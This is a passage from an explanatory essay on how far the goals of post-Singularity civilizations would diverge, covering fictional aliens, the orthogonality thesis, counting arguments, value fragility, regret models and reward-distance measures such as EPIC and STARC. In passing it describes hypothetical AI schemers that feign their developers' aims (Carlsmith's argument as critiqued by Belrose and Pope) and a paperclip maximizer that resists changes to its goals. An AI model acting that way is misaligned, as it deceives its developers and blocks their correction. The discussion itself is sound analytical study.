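# How far the goals of post-Singularity civilizations would diverge

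## The question and the ideas behind it

A post-Singularity civilization is one whose future is controlled by minds much more intelligent than the species that founded it. Those minds may be machines, uploaded brains (brains copied into software) or heavily altered descendants of the founders. If several such civilizations exist on worlds that have never been in contact, their goals might be very similar or have almost nothing in common. The debate over this question has no founding text. Philosophers, writers on artificial intelligence and astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have each addressed parts of it, often while arguing about something else.

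A civilization remade by superintelligence need not want territory, honour, revenge or mates, the motives that film and pulp fiction give aliens and that human audiences easily understand. Its ruling minds may have no bodies to feed, no offspring to protect and no rivals to impress. In that case, nothing obvious would determine what they want instead.

### Aliens as altered humans

In *Imagining the Alien*, the Caltech astronomer Djorgovski (2025) traces the habit of projecting human life onto other worlds over several centuries. An 1835 newspaper hoax populated the Moon with furred, bat-winged humans. H. G. Wells meant *The War of the Worlds* partly as a comment on imperialism, and later invasion stories kept the plot of conquest. On pulp covers from the 1930s to the 1950s, monsters take an unexplained interest in human women. Djorgovski finds exceptions in a few authors. In Stanisław Lem's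 *Solaris*, the alien mind is a planet-wide ocean, and in Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Roadside Picnic*, the visitors land, ignore humanity and leave their litter behind.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a mechanism for the habit. The title is science-fiction fans' slang for characters who may look alien but think like humans. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English-speaker of the late twentieth century. A human brain is too complicated for another human to model part by part, so people use their own brains to predict one another. They imagine, usually without noticing, what they would do if they felt the same anger or held the same belief. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference. It works among humans because members of a sexually reproducing species must share nearly all their complex mental machinery.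 It fails for a mind with emotions the observer has never felt, because the observer's brain has nothing to simulate them with.

His example is the magazine cover on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a property of the woman herself, visible to anyone, without working out what a creature with the monster's evolutionary history would find attractive.

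Readers of the essay replied that storytellers have good reasons for writing humanlike aliens. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in the comments that writers who know they cannot invent a real alien may sensibly settle for "hypothetical humans", who differ from people in one or two ways the writer wants to explore. Another commenter recalled reviewers of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* complaining that its characters were too alien to care about. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits* reopened the discussion, a commenter named OrphanWilde said that *Star Trek* tells stories about humanity and was never meant to predict alien contact. Another, stcredzero, worried that constantly stressing how alien aliens must be can become its own kind of mystification.

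The replies defend the authors but do not refute the diagnosis, because a story shaped for human readers is no evidence of what real aliens want. But the diagnosis only removes one reason to expect alien goals to resemble human ones. It is not evidence that they differ. Djorgovski himself points out that convergent evolution on Earth has produced very similar forms and behaviours in separate lineages, although in a shared environment.

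### Singularity, goals and motives

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) used the word Singularity for the creation of superhuman intelligence. A civilization reaches its Singularity when it creates minds much more intelligent than its own members, and those minds then shape its future. Vinge listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. The route affects the goals of these minds, because an enhanced brain starts with an animal's wants, while a machine written from scratch may not have them.

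Vinge also reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Goals beyond that wall may still be partly predictable, because it is easier to predict what an agent wants than what it will do. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot foresee the moves. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that forecasts about a superintelligence need not be hopeless, because we can consider what its designers intended, what it may have inherited from a human template, and which means would serve almost any goal.

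That last possibility rests on a distinction between two sorts of goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The paperclip machine would try to keep itself in working order so that it could go on making paperclips, whereas most people value survival for itself. The contrast with fiction therefore needs some care, because a fleet might seize a planet for honour or to make paperclips, and an observer could not tell which from the seizure alone.

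An agent's goal system consists of its final goals and the rules by which it weighs and revises them. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goals include becoming the type of agent that acts from compassion. Pursuing that goal means changing its own goal system, whereas a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips has reason to resist any change to its goals.

Evolved motives are wants that natural selection tends to produce in animals, such as hunger. Bostrom would not be surprised if an unknown intelligent species cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and protecting its young. A social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. He argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

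### Why old civilizations may be postbiological

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), Steven J. Dick, a historian of the debate over extraterrestrial life, argues that most civilizations in the universe are probably no longer made up of evolved animals. He expects a postbiological universe, in which most intelligence is artificial rather than biological. The list of motives above might be a fair guide to most civilizations if they were still made up of evolved animals.

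Dick's argument starts with the age of the oldest Sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then takes some five billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth, the first civilizations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in this galaxy four or five billion years ago. Humanity is the only known example of how long a civilization can last, and it shows only that one can survive for about a century after developing radio. But Dick sees no firm upper limit for a civilization that learns to survive asteroid impacts and similar catastrophes. He also assumes that culture changes much faster than biology. Under what he calls the Intelligence Principle, a society that can raise its intelligence will do so, or will endanger itself by failing to.

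Dick estimates that civilizations move from biological to artificial intelligence within about a thousand years of building their first electronic computers. If a civilization lasts a billion years, its biological phase is one millionth of its lifetime, so he concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological.

That figure depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows whether civilizations last a billion years, and Dick concedes that the study of culture has no accepted theory from which the Intelligence Principle could follow. The conclusion would still hold if lifetimes were much shorter. With lifetimes of a hundred thousand years, the same calculation would leave only one civilization in a hundred in its biological phase. But the conclusion would be wrong if civilizations generally failed to make the transition, whether through early collapse or lasting restraint.

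Participants in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) explored the hypothesis that biological life might inevitably produce enormous postbiological minds, at least somewhere in the universe. According to the model in *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), a postbiological civilization whose technology improves quickly enough would remain detectable for less than about 20 years. If the model is right, the failure of searches to find such civilizations is weak evidence about whether they exist. There is also no known case for testing claims about their goals.

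Dick's argument is also more about what minds are made of and what they can do than about what they want. The Intelligence Principle gives all civilizations in a postbiological universe a common drive to increase knowledge, although he writes that the psychology of biological beings "no longer rules" there, which might suggest goals of every kind. Dick treats what they would do with the knowledge as a question of values. He compares Isaac Asimov's robots, which try to steer events for the good, with Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, machines programmed to seek out and destroy life.

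### Possibility, history and stakes

Arguments about how far goals would diverge tend to conflate three questions: how many goals are possible, which of them civilizations would actually come to hold, and how much the differences would matter to those who hold the goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. He asks the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which humans form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in that space, and seem far apart only because we are used to comparing people with each other. None of this indicates how often any particular goal would occur. Similarly, an alphabet permits an immense number of five-hundred-page books, nearly all of them gibberish, but the books people have written are clustered in a tiny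 part of that range. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal.

The goals that civilizations would actually adopt depend on the processes that produce them and their successors. Someone can fully accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect most civilizations to have similar goals, if the same pressures act on all of them. It is also coherent to think that the set of possible goals is rather small, but that chance determines which of them arise on each world.

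Even if we agreed on what goals civilizations would end up with, we would still not know how much each stands to lose from the others' choices. A useful measure is regret, the share of achievable value that one agent loses, by its own standards, when another chooses the outcome. Suppose two civilizations both want as many happy lives as possible, but one counts only lives lived in bodies of flesh, which take a thousand times as much energy as lives in software. If that civilization decides how to use a galaxy's energy, the other gets one thousandth of the value it could have had, a regret of 99.9 per cent. If the other decides, every life is in software and the first civilization's regret is 100 per cent.

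Most people would call those two goals nearly identical. But very different goals can be easy to reconcile. For example, a civilization that wants only to count the sand on its own beaches loses nothing when a neighbour turns the next star system into paperclips.

### Three positions

Those who expect goals to diverge widely argue that the space of possible minds is vast, and they doubt that anything confines civilizations to a small part of it. Evolution may give founding species similar motives, but their machine successors need not inherit those motives and could depart further from them with each redesign. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky doubts that all intelligent species share even a sense of humour, and he rejects the idea that values must hold for every possible mind in order to count. Djorgovski compares humans to household pets, which cannot follow most of human culture even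 though they share a planet and an evolutionary history with their owners. The goals of advanced extraterrestrials might be just as far beyond human understanding. This comparison is limited as evidence of divergence, because goals that humans cannot understand could still be the same everywhere.

The rival view holds that post-Singularity civilizations would have similar goals because common causes act on all of them. Some of its defenders point to evolution, inheritance from the founders or competition, and others to reasoning itself. Yudkowsky once held the last of these positions. In *Singularity Analysis*, written a decade before his essay on fictional aliens, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a mind would lose its arbitrary goals as it grew more intelligent, because moral questions are questions of truth and truths are more stable than lies. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least for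 the kinds of AI humans could design, there is a point beyond which this outcome is certain. He also allowed a slight possibility that superintelligences would take irrevocably different paths and end in a few opposed classes.

Other versions of the narrow view rely on social life. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, the futurist Smart (2021) suggests that a tendency toward ethics and empathy may grow naturally out of networked intelligence. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 forum post, considers whether mature civilizations can have only a few stable forms of government, so that different starting cultures arrive at similar arrangements. Its author doubts several of the assumptions involved and observes that the intuitions behind much writing on superintelligence come from science fiction to a surprising degree.

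A third position accepts that goals would fall in a narrow region but denies that the differences within it would be small. Two species that both evolved, live in groups and hold moral beliefs may still each regard the other's way of life as an atrocity. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, for example, humans meet a species that eats its own children. Superintelligence could raise the stakes of such a disagreement, because a mind that can rearrange a galaxy to suit one conception of a good life can also exclude every other. This position conflicts with the narrow view only if similar goals are taken to guarantee that civilizations would be content with one another's choices.

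All three positions depend on how a civilization's goals change over its history. The space of possible goals limits what any civilization could want, and natural selection gives the founding species its first motives. The species then builds its successors, or turns into them, and some of those motives pass on while others disappear. The successors can rewrite their own minds, and they may come to want something else through reflection, the process by which an agent examines and revises its goals as it learns and thinks more. Competition may remove civilizations or factions whose goals put them at a disadvantage, unless a singleton has formed, meaning a single decision-making order strong enough to prevent competition within its territory. Survivors may behave alike even where their final goals differ, because they need the same resources, strike bargains or adopt common norms. A later stage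 can undo the effects of an earlier one. If self-modification scatters goals widely, a common evolutionary start matters little, and if only one sort of goal can withstand competition, the earlier variety disappears.

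## The size of the space of possible goals, and distances within it

People who expect goals to diverge widely usually start with the space of possible minds, where the more similar two minds are, the closer together they are. If this space is vast, minds that arise independently might seem unlikely to end up close together.

### A map of possible minds

In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky drew the space of possible minds as nested regions. All humans fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than humans but would still be people in a sense we would recognise. A wider volume holds posthuman minds, meaning everything a transhuman might grow into. These regions all lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes artificial minds too odd to count as posthuman. The sphere is part of a still larger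 space of optimization processes, where Yudkowsky puts natural selection, which designs complicated organisms without being a mind.

A civilization whose members improve themselves step by step stays, by definition, inside the posthuman volume, while one that builds a mind from scratch could end up anywhere in the sphere. The map has no scale for either region, so it doesn't show which of these civilizations would move further from its founders.

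Yudkowsky suggested that two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. A commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible designs is very large but rejected the comparison. He replied that ATP synthase is a building block, like the word "the" in English. Every English text contains that word, but an English novel may still have more in common with a Russian novel than *Hamlet* has with a restaurant menu. Similarly, the number of parts two minds share does not determine how similar their goals are.

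Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all such minds share some property has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it gets as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a smaller figure. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 300 million digits.

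These figures are good reasons to distrust the claim that "every superintelligence would want X" when its only support is that the speaker cannot imagine wanting anything else. They do not refute a claim supported by an argument. For example, no mind with a billion bits of memory can store two billion random bits, however many minds there are. Arbital also allows that most designs might share a property, and concludes only that we can perhaps find an unusual design that lacks it.

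The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) argues in *The Universe of Minds* that there are infinitely many possible minds. He treats every mind as a program, which is a string of binary digits that can be read as a whole number, so minds can be put in a numbered list. To show that the list never ends, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N and copies it, changing the favourite number to N + 1. Repeating this step gives as many different minds as there are whole numbers.

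The proof works, but an infinite set of minds may still contain very little variety in goals, which is the variety that matters to their neighbours. Every mind in that series could have the same final goal. The same is true of Yampolskiy's second proof, in which the minds differ only in how long they pause after each step of computation.

### Can a very intelligent mind want anything?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This contradicts the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds would want the same things. If they did, the narrow view could hold even in a vast space of minds. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he reasons that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He admits some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory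 for a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The obvious objection is that a very intelligent mind would discover truths, perhaps moral ones, that changed what it wanted. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1998. Bostrom first answers with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still keep making paperclips.

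Bostrom does not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation, so he gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs move it to do. Or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system that steers the world towards a goal even though nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

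Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom says only that such a man could still be an excellent planner, and takes no side on whether he is irrational. Likewise, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a mind could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

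This defence depends largely on the narrow definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks that real superintelligences would also be rational in Parfit's wider sense can accept Bostrom's whole argument and still expect them to agree on goals. The thesis predicts divergence only if minds that plan well but don't respond to the reasons Parfit has in mind are common, and Bostrom argues only that they are possible.

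*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence always comes with values built in, and that stories about paperclip machines are highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values. This is plausible for animals, and may also be true of the species that start civilizations. But it does not show that a designed mind must have values of the same sort, since a chess program searches for good moves without needing to survive or flourish.

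*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously from orthogonality that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, whether human welfare or the objective moral good. This limits how confident anyone should be that a civilization's machines will share its founders' goals, but it gives no estimate of how often those goals would differ.

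### From counting to likelihood

The step from "most possible goals are alien" to "most civilizations will have alien goals" is a counting argument. In a counting argument, someone infers that the actual outcome will probably have some property because most possibilities in a large set have it.

The best-known attack on this style of reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024). It parodies an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. According to that argument, very many goals would give an AI system a reason to scheme (to pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others) and only a few would make it honest, so training should usually produce schemers.

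Neural networks learn to add two four-digit numbers from only 992 worked examples, although counting the possibilities would suggest that they will memorise the examples and fail on new sums. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to assign answers to questions has about 430 million digits. The number of assignments that get the 992 examples right also has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those assignments are wrong on nearly every other question.

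Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained some. Some of these were close neighbours of a network found by ordinary training, which scored 98.5 per cent on new data, while the bad ones did little better than a coin toss. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad ones. Anyone who counted the possible networks without knowing how training works would very confidently have predicted the wrong result.

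Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is one third. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is one half. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is one quarter. Each method treats the possibilities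 equally, so the puzzle has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord.

The phrase "a random goal" has the same defect. We could spread probability evenly over program texts, patterns of behaviour or lists of wants, and each choice would produce a different mix of civilizations. In a forum comment, Belrose asked how anyone could call mind-space "enormously broad" without a non-arbitrary measure on it.

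A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* tried to get round this by arguing that, although there may be many ways to spread the probability, almost all of them give a tiny share to minds that care about human happiness unless we add some very specific information. The post's writer replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. He pointed out that most of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would build one without legs, so counting would lead us to expect clever animals to have no legs, yet selection produces legs all the time. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how humanity might fare after advanced AI, uses the example of flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly and very few genomes code for working wings, but aircraft and winged animals are common because engineers and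 evolution both selected for flight.

Another defence of counting gives simpler goals more weight instead of weighting all goals equally. Suppose a mind has a thousand bits of memory, and one goal takes a hundred bits to write down. The other nine hundred bits can be anything, so 2^900 memory states contain that goal. A goal that takes two hundred bits leaves eight hundred free, so only 2^800 memory states contain it. If every memory state is equally likely, the simpler goal is 2^100 times as likely as the other. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" for this reason.

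The parody does not refute this version of the counting argument. The rule for addition takes far fewer bits to write down than a list of 992 memorised sums, so if we count whole networks, including their unused space, more of them have learned to add than have memorised the sums. The argument still counts against a network having human values, because those values take a great many bits to write down.

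The more heavily we favour simple goals, the more often civilizations would share one. With equal weights on 2^1,000,000,000 goals, two civilizations would practically never arrive at the same one. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, a goal that takes only ten bits could have a probability of about one in a thousand, and about one pair of civilizations in a million would share that particular goal. Civilizations might then all be alien to us but rather like one another. But the same commenter pointed out that "pick a goal at random" is itself a short instruction. A mind that took its goal from whatever happened to be in memory when it was switched on would be simple to specify, yet each such mind would have a different goal.

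It is also unclear what simplicity means. Belrose and Pope object that if "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely things short names", then "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith himself finds discussions of simplicity vague about which notion people mean and in what sense training selects for it. How short a goal's description can be also depends on the language. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes that length by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but when the descriptions are short, this change may account for the whole difference in length between two goals.

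Belrose and Pope also doubt that minds contain goals as things that can be counted. The counting argument for scheming seems to assume a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents could be swapped while the planning machinery stayed the same. They expect trained systems to consist instead of many habits that respond to circumstances, which observers later describe as a goal. A mind with a fully separate slot would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its present goal in case the goal changed, which is inefficient. If they are right, a superintelligence trained this way would have wants tangled up with its skills and history, and we could learn more about those wants from its history than from the size of the space of possible goals. This applies less to minds that set out to redesign themselves, since they might find a separate slot worth the inefficiency.

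According to the 2026 post, a count of possible goals still provides some evidence, but the evidence weakens as the count departs from how the minds are actually made. This seems a better conclusion than the "no evidence" of Belrose and Pope's title. Someone who knew nothing about a distant civilization's history would be unwise to bet that it wanted what we want.

### A tiny region with a million minds in it

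Even if some common cause confines civilizations to a small part of the space of possible goals, their goals may still differ greatly. "Small" can mean two things here, and a toy model shows how much the two meanings differ.

If a mind consists of 100 features, each either present or absent, there are 2^100 possible minds, a little over a million trillion trillion. If evolution fixes 80 of those features in every intelligent species and leaves the other 20 open, the remaining minds make up one part in 2^80 of the space, or less than one in a trillion trillion. That tiny fraction still includes 2^20 minds, just over a million.

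We can measure the distance between two minds by counting the features on which they differ. Two minds drawn at random from the whole space differ on any given feature half the time, so on average they differ on 50 of the 100 features. Two minds from the region where evolution has fixed 80 features can differ only on the other 20, so on average they differ on 10. Fixing those 80 features divides the number of possible minds by about a trillion trillion, but it divides the typical distance between them by only five.

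The number of possible minds shrinks much faster than the average distance between them because each fixed feature halves the number but reduces the average distance by only half a feature. Writers who stress how little of the space human minds occupy and writers who stress how much people differ may therefore both be describing the same region correctly.

The minds in this region are still very close together compared with those in the whole space. Even the two most different ones differ on only 20 features, and fewer than one in a billion random pairs from the whole space would be that close. An observer used to the whole space would consider the region's million minds near-copies, much as Bostrom considered Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill.

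The model's main weakness is that it treats all features as equally important. The 20 open features might be like favourite numbers, which nobody else need care about, or one of them might determine whether the mind objects to suffering. Counting the features that differ therefore doesn't measure how much the difference would harm a mind's neighbours.

### What one agent loses when another chooses

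Regret measures that cost, and a formula makes it exact. Let U_A(x) be the value that agent A puts on an outcome x. Let a be the outcome A would choose, b the outcome B would choose and w the worst possible outcome by A's standards. Then A's regret when B chooses is

regret = (U_A(a) − U_A(b)) / (U_A(a) − U_A(w))

It is 0 if B's choice is as good as A's own and 1 if B's choice is the worst A can imagine.

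Suppose A values ten goods equally, perhaps including friendship, knowledge and beauty. Whoever is in charge can divide a single budget among these goods or waste it, and wasting it has zero value for A. B's values are almost the same as A's and have the same mathematical form.

In the first case, A measures value by multiplying together the amounts of the ten goods. A would give each good a tenth of the budget. B is just like A but ignores one good, so B gives a ninth to each of the other nine and nothing to the tenth. Because one of the amounts is zero, the product is zero, and B's outcome is worthless by A's standards even though it contains more of the other nine goods than A would have produced.

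In the second case, A adds up the square roots of the ten amounts, so the first unit of a good is worth more to A than the hundredth. Dividing the budget equally gives A ten times the square root of one tenth, or about 3.16. B again ignores one good, so B's division gives A nine times the square root of one ninth, or 3. A's regret is about 5 per cent.

In the third case, A adds up the amounts of the ten goods, so a unit of any good is always worth the same. B values these goods too, along with an eleventh that is worthless to A. B values the eleventh 1 per cent more than each of the others and, with no diminishing returns, puts the whole budget into it. A gets nothing it values, so its regret is 100 per cent.

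If A had been in charge, B would have received ordinary goods worth 1 for each unit of budget instead of its favourite, worth 1.01, so B's regret would have been about 1 per cent. Regret can therefore be much larger for one agent than for the other, whereas distance on a map is the same in both directions.

The type of disagreement also matters. The table shows A's regret for each combination of a form of value and one of the two ways B differs from A. In the product form, a slightly higher exponent represents B's preference for the eleventh good.

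| How A combines the ten goods | B ignores one of the ten | B adds an eleventh good and weights it 1 per cent more |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 100% | 62% |
| Sum of square roots | 5% | 5% |
| Plain sum | 0% | 100% |

Omitting one good can matter little to an agent that adds up the values of its goods but ruin an agent that multiplies them. An agent that adds up the square roots of the amounts of many goods would lose little if one good were omitted or another added. So we can predict very little from knowing that two agents have "nearly the same values" until we know how those values combine and which ones have been left out or added.

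These percentages also assume that amounts of value mean something beyond a ranking. If A took the tenth root of its product, it would rank every possible division of the budget exactly as before, but the 62 per cent in the table would shrink to about 9. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) uses gambles to fix the scale, defining one future as more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the first or of near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. An agent that multiplies and one that takes the tenth root of the product would accept different gambles, so they have different values, even though they would make the same choices when outcomes were certain.

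### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky made the best-known case that small differences in goals would eliminate almost all value. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail. He meant worth by human standards, including the standards humans use to revise their morals.

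Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly everything humans value except the wish to avoid repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was not sure this is possible. He said that more than one such omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be.

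These examples fit the first case above, a product with one factor missing. His other example, a universe tiled with paperclips, is closer to the third, because an optimizer finds something it likes a little better than anything we value and uses all its resources to produce it. The argument only works if the agent has great power as well as a fault in its values, since a person who never got bored could not make a whole galaxy repeat one experience.

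Yudkowsky did not object to a galaxy of strange beings trading incomprehensible goods, and expected something like it if things went well. But he claimed that people who welcome such a future, and think it will arrive whatever the machines want, are relying on values of their own that the machines may lack. He thought most possible minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found.

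Some of the disagreement was about how likely the fatal omissions are. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, argued that evolution cannot work on indestructible things, so every naturally evolved being must be fragile and value protecting itself. The commenter held that a designed creature might have paperclip values, but an evolved one would not. This could make aliens more familiar than Yudkowsky supposed. It would not make them safe, because a species that wants to protect itself may still have no sense of boredom.

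*On the fragility of values* contains a more technical objection. Suppose a machine maximizes the sum of U, a complete and correct statement of human values, and W, some alien goal. If raising U takes few resources, the machine will raise it, and the world it runs will be good. Values would then be fragile while we are trying to write them down and fairly robust afterwards, even in a mixture. But this result depends mostly on the condition that U takes few resources to raise. With square roots, the first units of any good add the most value for the resources used, so the machine produces some of everything. With plain sums and a single budget, the machine devotes all its resources to whichever of the two yields even slightly more per unit of resources, and if that is W, we are back in the third case.

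Another objection in the same discussion is that a thing can be plentiful without anyone maximizing it. People produce a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, without wanting it. If B ignores one of A's ten goods but a hundredth of the budget goes to it by accident, A keeps about 24 per cent of its value under the product rule, rather than none. This is a real weakness in the claim that one missing value ruins everything. How reassuring it is depends on what a superintelligence would produce by accident, and there is no reason to expect that to include many friendships.

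Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to disagreements among humans. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they please, nature flourishes and bargaining has replaced war. Even this future, they argue, could lose most of its possible value. It might treat digital minds as property, stay small when a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times better, or act on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, represents the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so doing badly on any one of them loses most of the possible value.

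They call a moral view "easygoing" if on that view a wide range of futures comes close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. They found it surprisingly hard to state an easygoing view, and conclude that most plausible views are fussy, though their own intuitions were less certain. On a fussy view, we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who would refuse that gamble has some reason to think her values are closer to the square roots than to the product.

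Three theories of wellbeing disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only the quality of experience matters, while others think that getting what one wants matters, or that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves. Today these theories have much the same practical implications, because money, health and education improve wellbeing under all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the theories. For example, it could fill its worlds with machines that felt constant bliss but had no friendships. A hedonist might consider this close to perfect, while someone who thinks friendship is good in itself might consider it nearly worthless.

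Everyone in that dispute falls within the human dot on Yudkowsky's map, and their regrets would grow enormously even if their goals stayed the same.

### Measuring the distance between goals

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a machine learns to earn numerical rewards, have tried to define the distance between goals precisely. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the machine might take. They rate a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by the total reward it would collect on average, with later rewards counting for less.

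Subtracting one list of rewards from the other does not measure how far apart the two goals are. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a list far from the original but leaves the machine's goal unchanged. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but gives the machine the opposite goal.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes potential shaping, which consists of extra rewards for reaching promising positions. These rewards cancel out over time and leave the best policy unchanged. EPIC then computes the correlation between the two resulting reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rise and fall exactly in step, and 1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. EPIC is a pseudometric, which means, as *Reward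 Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, that two reward functions can be at distance zero without being identical. This is useful when different numbers express the same goal. Gleave and colleagues also proved that the distance limits regret, so a policy that is best for one reward function cannot do too badly by another one nearby.

This guarantee compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward function. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that the loss should instead be compared with the range between the best and the worst that an agent can achieve, as in the formula above. They found that a small EPIC distance guarantees nothing by that standard. Their own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes account of how the environment works. It ignores differences in how rewards are spread across an action's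 possible results, as long as the expected reward is the same. It then scales the reward functions to a common size and measures how far apart they are.

Under STARC, two goals have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case regret always lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. The worst case covers any change of policy that one agent would welcome, even if the new policy is not its favourite. In the researchers' tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

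In the third case above, A and B agree about ten goods and B slightly prefers an eleventh. Treat each unit of budget as one choice among the eleven. The two lists of values look almost the same, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what an agent wants, so EPIC and STARC both discard it. What remains is that A wants anything but the eleventh good and B wants the eleventh, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. If we add the option of wasting the budget, which both agents rate at zero, the distance drops to about 0.4, because A and B now agree that the ten goods are better than waste. A's regret is total in both versions. To judge how close the two goals are, we should therefore compare what A and B would choose rather than what they value.

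*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all reward functions have a STARC distance close to 0.5 from one another, halfway between agreement and opposition. In the toy model, two random minds likewise differed on about half their features. If civilizations drew their goals at random, most of them would be neither natural allies nor natural enemies. Each would be indifferent to nearly everything the other wanted, which would be harmless at a distance but could be ruinous if they had to share resources. However, "almost all" again describes the share of possible goals, not how likely civilizations are to have them.

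The theory has other limits when applied to civilizations. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and both reward functions have to refer to the same ones, but two civilizations might not divide up the world in the same way. Skalse and colleagues also considered only one agent at a time and left the case of several agents responding to each other to future work.

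## The motives that evolution gives a species

Bostrom lists motives that he would not be surprised to find in an alien. A species has to evolve before it can found a civilization, so his list is a first guess at what such a species would want. It includes bodily needs such as food and social motives such as loyalty to the group and resentment of free-riders (those who benefit from cooperation without contributing).

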